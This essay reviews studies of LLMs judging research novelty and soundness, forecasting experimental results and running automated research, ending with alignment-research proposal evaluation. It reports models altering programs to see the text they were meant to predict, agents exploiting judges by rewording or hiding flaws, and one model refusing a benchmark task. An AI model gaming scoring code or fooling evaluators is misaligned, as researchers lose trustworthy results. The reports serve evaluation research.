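Giving the judges five related abstracts helped some and hurt others. In one case, a judge correctly labeled a combination of two concepts novel, then labeled it not novel when given a separate paper on each concept. In another, it correctly identified an idea as a mixture of known components, then labeled it novel because the retrieved papers didn't include that mixture. A newer model with unlimited web search cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with only the five abstracts, and scored 11 points lower. Specialized systems did even worse. A single cheap prompt beat both the Idea Novelty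 Checker and a later version of the AI Scientist judge by 8 to 29 points. Four of the study's authors had helped build the Idea Novelty Checker, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

### Phrases that claim novelty

A judge that reads only an abstract can't verify a claim such as "for the first time". Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 journal articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. Several ChatGPT models had graded the articles' titles and abstracts from one to four stars. Kousha and Thelwall searched the abstracts for 282 three-word phrases that both considered clear claims of novelty, and found at least one in 17.5% of abstracts.

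Abstracts with these phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher on average for overall quality, depending on the broad subject area. The gap was larger for originality. In health and life sciences, it was 0.116 stars for originality but only 0.002 for rigour. Abstracts that combined different kinds of claim, such as a "first" and a "novel approach", scored highest for originality.

Kousha and Thelwall caution that the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. Researchers who write that their study is the first may well be right, and longer abstracts have more room for such phrases and may score higher for other reasons. Human scores for the same articles could have helped, but the assessment had deleted them and kept only department averages. Articles with the phrases ranked higher under ChatGPT, relative to their department's average, in 33 of 34 subjects, but that comparison can't show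 how an expert would have scored each article.

Experiments that change only a paper's wording provide better evidence that wording affects scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by M. Li and colleagues (2026), who had LLMs rewrite 120 ICLR submissions to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five LLM reviewers generally gave the assertive versions higher scores and the cautious versions lower scores, though the effect varied between models. These were machine-learning papers, so the effect may differ in other fields.

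A language model that favors claims of novelty may not favor ideas that experts consider novel. Among 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, those that human reviewers rated as more novel were more likely to win funding. But when Machado (2026) had a ChatGPT model choose between pairs of these proposals, it did not favor the ones reviewers had rated as more novel.

### Judged novelty and later publications

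Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, tested whether LLM ratings of ideas predict what researchers go on to publish. An LLM wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them with a system that could retrieve papers from before June 2023 and half without retrieval. A different LLM rated them all. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025 for close matches, using embeddings. Each matching paper received a score:

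impact = 0.6 × citations (rescaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if published at a top conference

An idea's HindSight score is the impact of its best match, or zero if nothing matched. The table shows how this score correlated with the LLM's ratings.

| LLM's rating | Ideas written with retrieval | Ideas written without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Feasibility | +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Expected impact | −0.22 | −0.15 |
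| Overall quality | −0.07 | −0.12 |

Among ideas written with retrieval, those that the LLM rated as more novel were less likely to resemble influential later papers (the approximate 95% interval for the correlation is −0.46 to −0.10). None of the correlations for ideas written without retrieval was significant. Jiang suggests that those ideas varied less in quality. But the novelty correlations with and without retrieval don't differ significantly, so the data don't show that retrieval changed the relationship.

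Jiang concludes that LLMs overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. This conclusion is doubtful because the measure gives a zero to any idea that nobody else pursued, however good it is, and other researchers are least likely to be already pursuing unusual ideas. Even a perfect judge's novelty ratings could therefore correlate negatively with this score. Jiang acknowledges that the measure favors conformity and may undervalue revolutionary ideas.

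The score also depends heavily on where the matching paper appeared. The median for ideas written with retrieval was 0.403, almost exactly what publication at a top conference adds by itself, so citations seem to have mattered little for many of the ideas. A matching paper may also cover the same subject without having tested the same method.

The dates are also a problem, because the LLM that wrote the ideas had training data up to December 2023, six months after the cutoff for retrieved papers. This gap means the model could have learned from some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, though Jiang describes it as a safety margin. Ideas that repeated those papers would score well on HindSight and might rightly get low novelty ratings, which would add to the negative correlation.

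HindSight therefore provides reasonable evidence that an LLM's novelty ratings don't identify the directions a field will take, but almost none about whether highly rated ideas work. Asking a model to forecast an idea's experimental results addresses that question more directly.

### Approving flawed proposals

An LLM judge usually has to screen out bad research as well as unoriginal research. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell if a proposed experiment would properly test its hypothesis. They turned 1,099 ICLR submissions into proposals by extracting the hypotheses and experimental plans and leaving out the results. They used reviewers' soundness scores for the original papers to class 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound, and excluded papers with middling scores.

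Under a standard prompt, 12 models approved an average of 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. Under a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, they approved an average of 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, the most balanced model under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the stricter one.

At these average rates, the screening achieves little. If half of all proposals are sound, about 55% of those approved under the standard prompt will be sound. The strict prompt raises this to about 65% but rejects nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

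The ICLR reviewers had seen complete papers, so some of their complaints may have been about problems that aren't visible in a proposal. To check this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone, one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The researchers may have made mistakes too, but missing information in the proposals doesn't seem to explain the models' leniency.

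Models can reject a proposal when the flaw is obvious. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and introduced severe mismatches between the hypothesis and the experiment, which cut GPT-5.4's approval rate from 77% to 1%. The subtler flaws in real submissions are harder for models to detect. Even a system that retrieved related papers approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

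### Generating ideas to satisfy a judge

SciMON (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2024), an early system, uses past papers as inspiration and explicitly optimizes its ideas for novelty. When a system optimizes for an automated judge's score, it can raise that score by producing better ideas or by exploiting the judge's mistakes. For example, it could reword an old idea, combine claims from several papers, or describe a method too vaguely for the judge to match it to earlier work.

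Even a strict judge can end up approving an unsound proposal if an agent can resubmit it many times. Suppose a judge approves 20% of unsound proposals, and an agent keeps revising one until it passes. If each verdict is independent, the chance of approval within ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Real verdicts on similar versions are not independent, so a judge may reject the same flaw every time. But an agent that reads the judge's comments can learn to hide the flaw.

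Kousha and Thelwall describe a study by Kaneko (2026) of this kind of optimization. Software repeatedly paraphrased the abstracts of 640 manuscripts, using LLM reviewers' scores as feedback and trying to preserve the meaning. The manuscripts' ratings rose even though only the abstracts had changed.

Even without such optimization, LLM judges can prefer LLM-written work that experts like less. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers and had models write five alternatives to each from the same background literature. LLM judges rated the alternatives as highly novel and tended to score the best of the five above the paper's own question, especially when they saw all the questions together. Human experts preferred the papers' questions far more often than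 the LLM judges did, and found many of the alternatives too narrow or too closely tied to a single earlier paper.

Part of the LLM judges' preference comes from comparing the best of five questions with a single other question. If all six were equally good and the scores were random with no ties, one of the five would score highest 83% of the time. This selection effect can't explain why the preference grew when the judges saw the questions together. An idea generator that keeps its highest-scoring output selects in the same way, often from a much larger pool.

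Developers can also choose the wrong system. In Jiang's experiment, ideas written without a literature search had higher average ratings than ideas written with one, both for novelty (7.11 compared with 6.68) and for expected impact (8.17 compared with 7.87). A developer who relied on those ratings would have removed the search, although ideas written with it matched later papers about twice as often.

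The choice of prompt can have a similar effect. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing only the judge's prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer could therefore report a large gain in novelty without improving the ideas, by trying several prompts and keeping the most favorable one. Fixing the prompt in advance would prevent this. To check whether the generator had learned to exploit the judge, experts could search for earlier versions of a random sample of the winning ideas.

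## Forecasting results and running experiments instead of rating novelty

A research agent can keep getting undeserved high novelty scores because no experiment tests them. Forecasts of performance are easier to check, since running the experiment shows whether they were right. Several groups have therefore trained or prompted language models to predict results directly. Where experiments take few resources, others have run every proposal and judged each by its results.

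### Which of two ideas will perform better

Wen and colleagues gave models two methods for the same problem and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the methods and results from conference papers, and paired two methods only if a single paper had compared them, so that both had been tested in similar ways. The winner was the method that did better on more of the benchmarks. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

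Their system searches for related papers, summarizes them in full and passes the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the 6,000 pairs. It was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 51% without the extra training. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right idea with the pair shown in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so describing models without this training as no better than random may be too harsh.

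Twenty-five NLP researchers also judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each pair spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic, picked with hindsight, was right 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the 95% intervals are about 35% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 77% for the system, so chance could explain the gap. Still, the experts' poor result fits the human execution study, in which reviewers' forecasts of effectiveness had little visible relation to how the projects turned out.

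A model could also do well by remembering the answers. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues tested only pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search tool returned only earlier papers. They told the LLM that summarized the ideas to leave out results. Students then checked the test pairs by hand, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checks to 2.5% in the fourth.

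It is harder to rule out that the system relied on clues that have little to do with whether an idea works. Papers usually report that their method beat older ones, so picking the newer or more elaborate idea would often be right. The system's accuracy barely depended on which idea was newer, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead the system to pick it. Wen and colleagues then had an LLM suggest other clues and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81% of the time when a clue pointed to the winner and 69% when it didn't.

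One of these clues is close to novelty. The system was right on 82% of pairs in which the winner focused more on new concepts and mechanisms, but on only 61% of the rest. This suggests that the system may favor ideas that sound novel, though the evidence is mixed because it passed a similar test that compared entirely new methods with incremental ones. Such a bias would help it on published papers, where the new method usually wins, but cause mistakes on untested ideas, many of which fail.

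The nearest thing to a test on such ideas used projects from the human execution study. The system predicted whether each idea had beaten its baseline and was right in 21 of 33 cases (64%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 78%), which is compatible with guessing. If about two-thirds of the ideas lost to their baselines, always predicting a loss would have been about as accurate.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by benchmark score. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. They used the same rule about swapping the order.

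These pairs are easier than many real choices because the two scores in each pair differ by at least 0.8 SDs of the scores on that leaderboard. The model was right on 71% of the closest remaining pairs and about 85% of the others. The training and test ideas also come from the same years, so the model could learn which families of methods were winning at the time. One version trained to explain its answers sometimes favored an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

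Accuracy fell on 705 pairs from other fields with results published since 2024, where the best trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. If the trained model answered consistently on 85% of these pairs, it was right on about 58% of those. The same model scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues compare this with 51.4% for the untrained version of GPT-4.1, but the trained version scored 77%.

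### Choosing which experiments to run

An agent can benefit from forecasts that are often wrong, because it can propose far more experiments than it can run. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that language models given a report on the data picked the better of two solutions to a machine-learning problem 61.5% of the time. An agent that used these predictions to choose what to run converged six times faster than agents that relied on execution alone, and its results were 6% better.

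Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used forecasts of results, not novelty ratings, in an agent that improves a program step by step. At each step, the agent takes its best solution and writes 15 possible modifications. A language model sees the scores of earlier solutions, then compares the modifications in pairs in a knockout tournament. The agent runs only the winner. In a second version, the model first spends up to five minutes on pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data.

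Foster and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks and repeated every task ten times. They scored results on a scale where 0 is the worst result by any agent and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model's judgment | 0.711 |
| A language model's judgment after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
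| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on the hidden test | 0.759 |

The last two rows are upper limits, because the clock counted only the time spent on the chosen candidate. Judgment alone closed about 40% of the gap between random choice and the validation limit, and pilot experiments closed about 70%. Both versions reached the random agent's final score in roughly 15 hours. The gains are barely statistically significant. A run with either kind of guidance beat an unguided run about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals start at 51% and 50%.

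A separate test on 1,000 pairs of solutions suggests why the pilots helped. Single models picked the more promising solution 65% to 67% of the time, and combining three models raised that to 69%. Letting a model run experiments for five minutes helped more, raising accuracy to 79%, and four hours raised it to 84%. If scores follow a bell curve, accuracies of 67% and 79% correspond to correlations of about 0.5 and 0.8 between predictions and results. Both correlations are somewhat too high because Foster and colleagues left out near-ties.

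Results from earlier experiments help for the same reason. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 real experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 GPU-hours. They asked models to predict how much a proposed change would improve performance. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual improvements was 0.51 without past results and rose to 0.77 when the models were given records of other experiments in the same setup.

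In one setup, the weakest of 13 models with access to the records predicted better than the strongest model without them. Longer reasoning raised a model's correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while access to the records without the extra reasoning raised it to 0.89.

Records from other setups helped less and could mislead. For example, one proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. A simple statistical method that looked up similar experiments predicted an improvement, because comparable changes had helped in other setups. But this setup already used Muon, and the change made performance worse. A language model without any records predicted the decline almost exactly. Records should help least with the most novel ideas, since few earlier experiments resemble them.

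### Running every proposal

In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) ran every experiment that the agents proposed, including the ones they ranked last, to avoid missing results. Each agent received an NLP paper with its code and had to propose five small experiments that could show whether a direction deserved a larger study. The seven papers had all appeared in August or September 2026, so there was little follow-up work to copy. Each of six models worked on every paper twice, once alone and once as a team with two proposers, a critic and a lead. One attempt failed, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

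For each experiment, the agent wrote a hypothesis, a statistic and a threshold the statistic had to pass. It then estimated the probability of passing and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate model wrote the code and ran it on one GPU for up to 45 minutes. Kanke deleted the results and reran the code on a fresh machine, which gave a usable result for 412 experiments.

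Three LLM auditors judged whether each experiment was sound, meaning that it had followed its plan and produced valid evidence. They also rated its research value from 0 to 3, and a median of 2 or more counted as valuable. Before the experiments ran, two LLM judges had searched for earlier work, and an experiment counted as new if neither found a close match. Of the 415 experiments, 194 (47%) counted as sound, valuable and new.

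Many of the experiments were also predictable. Kanke had each model list ten obvious follow-ups after reading only the paper, and 44% of the experiments matched something on the lists. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the appendix. Three LLM reviewers classed 66% of the experiments as building on the paper, 24% as checking its claims and 5% as opening a new direction.

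The reviewers judged that 126 experiments were non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Of these, 73 (58%) were sound, valuable and new, compared with 121 of the other 289 (42%). The less obvious experiments were at least as good as the rest, but the size of the gap means little. This is partly because the two smaller models, which did worst overall, wrote only a fifth of the non-obvious experiments but 40% of the others, and partly because success here requires newness, which favors unfamiliar ideas. The reviewers also saw the results before judging how obvious an idea was, so this does not test ratings given in advance.

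### Why a missed threshold is not a failed experiment

The non-obvious experiments passed their thresholds less often than the others. This doesn't necessarily mean their results were weaker, because the agent chose how strong a result to require, and the same evidence can pass one threshold and fail another. For example, an improvement of 6 percentage points with a standard error of 2 passes if the agent required an improvement above 5 points. It fails if the agent required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above 5, because that end is at about 2.

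GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol used the stricter kind of threshold in 122 of their 140 experiments, and the other models rarely used it. The sound experiments from these two models passed 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two models also wrote two-thirds of the non-obvious experiments, so strict thresholds probably explain much of the lower pass rate for non-obvious experiments. For example, four agents tested the same hypothesis about how a model's errors affect its output, and the reviewers read all four results as support for it, but only the three agents that had set the threshold at 5 points passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and missed.

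An experiment can also miss its threshold because the hypothesis is wrong, which is useful to know. The reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. They found the evidence inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed. Counting every miss as a failure would therefore penalize agents for testing their ideas strictly.

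### Forecasts, first choices and novelty labels

Kanke scored the agents' probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the result passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, about a fifth lower than the 0.240 scored by a baseline that gave every experiment the pass rate from the other six papers. Noticing how strict each threshold was could explain only a little of the agents' skill. Among the sound experiments, a forecaster who knew only the type of threshold could have improved from 0.232 to about 0.221.

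Searching the literature and designing the experiments did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five plans, forecast about as well. The average forecast of six such outside models scored 0.179, slightly better than the agents.

The agents' rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent wrote first did about as well. The top-ranked experiment was ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), and it was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

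Agents tended to write down the obvious experiments first, then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. The outside models also favored obvious experiments. On average, their first choice was less likely than a random pick to be non-obvious and go beyond the paper. An agent that let these models choose its experiments would drop many of the more unusual ones, even though those were no worse than the rest.

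Screening for novelty would not have been a reliable remedy, because the experiments an agent kept would have depended on which judge it used. Of the two judges that searched for earlier work, Claude Opus 5.5 found a close match for 28 experiments (7%) and GPT-6.1 Sol for 117 (28%). They agreed on about 77% of the experiments, but they would have agreed on 69% by chance because both called most experiments new (kappa = 0.27).

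Every label in the study comes from a language model, and Kanke had no human baseline. Two of the three auditors were models that also proposed and ran experiments. When Kanke had another model plant defects in ten experiments, the auditors caught eight and raised no false alarms about the originals. The auditors agreed with each other moderately well on research value (kappa 0.56 to 0.69) but poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan (0.09 to 0.32). Agreement between models could reflect preferences that human experts don't share. The auditors also had access to the results, and they gave higher ranks to sound experiments that had passed their thresholds.

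A single agent's set of five experiments cost about $15 to propose, code and run, or about $3 per experiment. At that price, there is little reason to spend long choosing which to run first.

### Learning from the results

After the human execution study, Si and colleagues built a system that runs ideas automatically and uses the results to write better ones. It works in rounds:

1. A language model reads a working program and proposes a batch of 50 or 80 changes.
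2. A coding model turns each idea into edits to the program and corrects edits that don't fit the existing code.
3. The system runs the edited programs in parallel and records their scores.
4. In the next round, half of the new ideas combine or vary changes that beat the original program. For the other half, the model sees a random sample of earlier ideas and has to propose something completely different.
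5. In later rounds, the share of variations grows and the share of new directions shrinks.

Si and colleagues tried this on two problems. In the first, the program trains a small language model to solve math problems, and ten rounds of search raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment reached 68.8%, and luck in picking the top result could explain a difference that small. In the second, the program trains a language model from scratch until its prediction error is low enough. The search cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

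The feedback helped GPT-5 on the second problem, where three rounds of search beat picking the best of the same number of ideas written without feedback.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet got the best math result by finding that a simpler training rule, without two of the original's corrections, worked better in this setup, and then tuning the settings. The idea was not especially original, so a novelty judge would probably have given it a low score.

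Si and colleagues had an LLM sort the ideas into those that only changed settings and those that required new code. Whether an idea requires new code is a rough guide to how far it departs from the original program, though this isn't the same as novelty. The table shows average and best results for both groups. For the second problem, lower error is better.

| Problem and model | Ideas with new code | Settings only: average, best | New code: average, best |
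|---|---|---|---|
| Math accuracy, GPT-5 | 95% | 45.0%, 50.2% | 44.5%, 60.0% |
| Math accuracy, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59% | 48.4%, 69.4% | 45.0%, 67.4% |
| Math accuracy, Claude 4.5 Opus | 96% | 44.4%, 50.4% | 46.5%, 61.6% |
| Prediction error, GPT-5 | 85% | 3.254, 3.195 | 3.894, 3.170 |
| Prediction error, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69% | 3.251, 3.208 | 3.679, 3.208 |
| Prediction error, Claude 4.5 Opus | 91% | 3.329, 3.147 | 3.419, 3.141 |

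Ideas with new code did worse on average in five of the six rows, but produced the best result in four and tied for it in another. This resembles the pattern people expect of novel research, with more failures and more large successes. However, the averages are better evidence than the best results, because 677 ideas had new code and only 123 did not, and the best of 677 attempts will usually beat the best of 123 even if both kinds are equally promising.

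Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make it more likely to write ideas that earn a high reward. The reward was the score of the executed idea, or zero if the code failed. On the math problem, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the highest reward in each round did not improve.

Training had pushed the model toward simple ideas that were likely to run. On the second problem, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first batch were versions of two simple changes, and by the end 119 of 128 were. The two were changing how the network rescales its internal values and averaging saved copies of the model. Suppose a simple idea runs successfully 95% of the time and scores 0.50, while a complicated one runs 40% of the time and scores 0.60 when it does. Their average rewards are about 0.48 and 0.24, so training favors the simple idea even though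 the complicated one scores higher when it runs.

Models can also game experimental results. During early development, they several times changed the program so that it had access to the text it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to lock down the scoring code. Si and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements carry over to larger models or other data.

### Novelty as a way to keep a search varied

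This collapse suggests that a search needs ideas that differ from the ones it has already tried, whether or not anyone has published them. Several of the search's ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months, which the models had not looked up. A reviewer could have rated these ideas low on novelty, but they were still new to the search.

If the ideas outside the two common changes all differed from each other, the number of distinct ideas in the batch fell from 79 to 11. For independent ideas with the same average and spread, the best of 79 should be about 2.4 SDs above average and the best of 11 only about 1.6. The loss of variety would make the search's best result about 0.8 SDs worse, even if the typical idea stayed just as good.

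Studies of other agents found a similar pattern. In *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents that explored a wider range of changes tended to get better results than others using the same language model. When the same agent ran on different models, variety mattered less than skills such as reasoning and coding. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on a benchmark of machine-learning competitions. These are correlations, and better agent design may explain both the variety and the success.

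Varied ideas also don't necessarily score high on novelty. The system in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* had the highest win rate of any AI method on two benchmarks that execute the ideas. Its methods weren't significantly more novel than those of the agent from the human execution study, but they were more feasible.

Novelty therefore seems more useful for keeping a search from repeating itself than for predicting which idea will succeed, though there is still little evidence for the first use. Si and colleagues tried penalizing similar ideas during reinforcement learning but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds. In their summary for general readers, they call consistently generating truly novel ideas an open challenge. A proper test would run the same search on the same budget, with and without a rule that favors unfamiliar ideas, and compare the best results.

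### Matching human experts without inventing anything

Some agents now choose experiments as efficiently as human experts, at least on problems with quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight machine-learning problems. The person or model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for everyone. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and their best attempt at each problem became the human baseline.

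The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

The multiplier is 2 if a model takes 20 hours to reach the final score an expert reached in 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there are few problems and results varied greatly between them. The model refused one of the eight problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn left out of its average. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

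The models did this without producing anything very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had an LLM with web access sort 540 final solutions from 18 models into four groups: standard recipes, new combinations of published parts, solutions that changed the structure of a published part, and solutions with an entirely new part. None of them fell into the last group, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. New combinations were the largest group among runs at least half as efficient as the experts. Such combinations would get only a middling score on some of the novelty scales described earlier.

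The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% were standard recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% changed a published part. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for invention to help, so we can't tell from these problems whether it would help on a larger project.

Models have also become better at predicting the next result during a run. For 1,173 experiments from the study, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the earlier results from the same run and asked for the next score. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation between runs allows. The experts were better at deciding whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable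 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The problems also suit this way of working because Jaffe and Sherburn designed them so that scoring is precise and usually takes under ten minutes. On four of the problems, they hid the scoring method and validation data from two models. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version. In response, both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly.

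## Judging proposals in automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems safe and to have them pursue the goals people intend. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading plan for the field, in which AI agents do a growing share of the research as they become more capable. Someone would still have to decide which of the agents' proposals are worth carrying out.

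Some alignment questions have a measurable answer. Suppose two proposals describe ways to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Researchers can train a small model with each method and give both models the same test. If reviewers preferred the worse method, the researchers will find out after a few hours of computing.

Other questions have no such test. Researchers can't safely release a powerful model where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it is deceptive. They rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then have to judge how relevant the results are to the model they care about. Forecasts of the risks from future systems are even harder to check, because those systems don't exist yet.

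Ratings of proposals matter more for questions such as how to detect deception, because later results may never correct a mistaken rating. A laboratory that passes over a good training method can still try it next month and see the score. But if it chooses a poor test for deception, it may find none and feel reassured, with no sign that another proposal would have found some.

### How TASTE collected expert preferences

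In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The final set had 45 questions.

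The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Automated selection, with some human feedback, reduced these to three per question, or 135 in total. One criterion was similarity to the human-written proposals. Baig and colleagues thought this criterion improved the proposals but made them less novel compared with the human work.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question and gave each an overall score from 1 (a typical LLM idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time alignment researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and could change their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the pair the researcher hadn't talked to.

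| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before discussion with only the strongly confident ones afterwards. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. It may have helped the confident researchers, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the rise.

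To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or label. The two proposals could come from different questions. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 such pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

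Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The estimate depends on which pairs of proposals the limit removed, and ranged from 70% to 82% when Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random instead. For many pairs, no researcher outside the labeler's discussion pair had scored both proposals, so the team compared scores from different people. Agreement was 83% where the same person had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and another supplied 27.

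These labels record experts' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that matched every label would predict these experts' opinions, which may not identify the projects that would work. The filter also removes disputed cases and close calls, where a funder most needs help.

A simple calculation shows how much the filter matters. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it independently with probability a. Then

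probability that they agree = a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, while agreement of 53% implies only 62%. Both accuracy estimates are too high if the researchers share mistaken assumptions, since they would then agree on wrong answers.

Baig and colleagues also had a language model classify the causes of 129 disagreements from recordings of the discussions. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An experiment could settle some of the disagreements about facts, but not those about how much weight each criterion deserves.

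### How the models did

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60% on TASTE, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, so Fable 5's result alone is weak evidence of any skill.

Some results suggest that Fable 5 wasn't just guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. It scored only 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question. Models tended to pick whichever proposal answered the question more directly, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models' accuracy on those pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

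Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was newer compared with existing safety research. These ratings correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with most of the models' own preferences. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, always choosing the proposal that a model rated newer would match about 65% to 72% of the researchers' preferences. In the main test, where models were asked directly which proposal the researchers preferred, no model exceeded 60%.

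The researchers therefore seem to have liked proposals that were novel, or at least rated as novel by a language model. Their instructions probably contributed, since they had to mark down ideas that added nothing to well-known papers. The correlations are also based on a few proposals that appear repeatedly and on labels mostly from two people. Even a reliable correlation would show only that experts favor novelty in safety proposals, since nobody knows which of the projects would have succeeded.

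In an online discussion of the paper, critics questioned its comparison of models with human researchers. The researchers could talk to each other and revise their scores, but the models couldn't, and their agreement was clearly better than chance only after the researchers had talked. One of the study's authors replied that letting a model reason for longer is a better use of computing than making it imitate a discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

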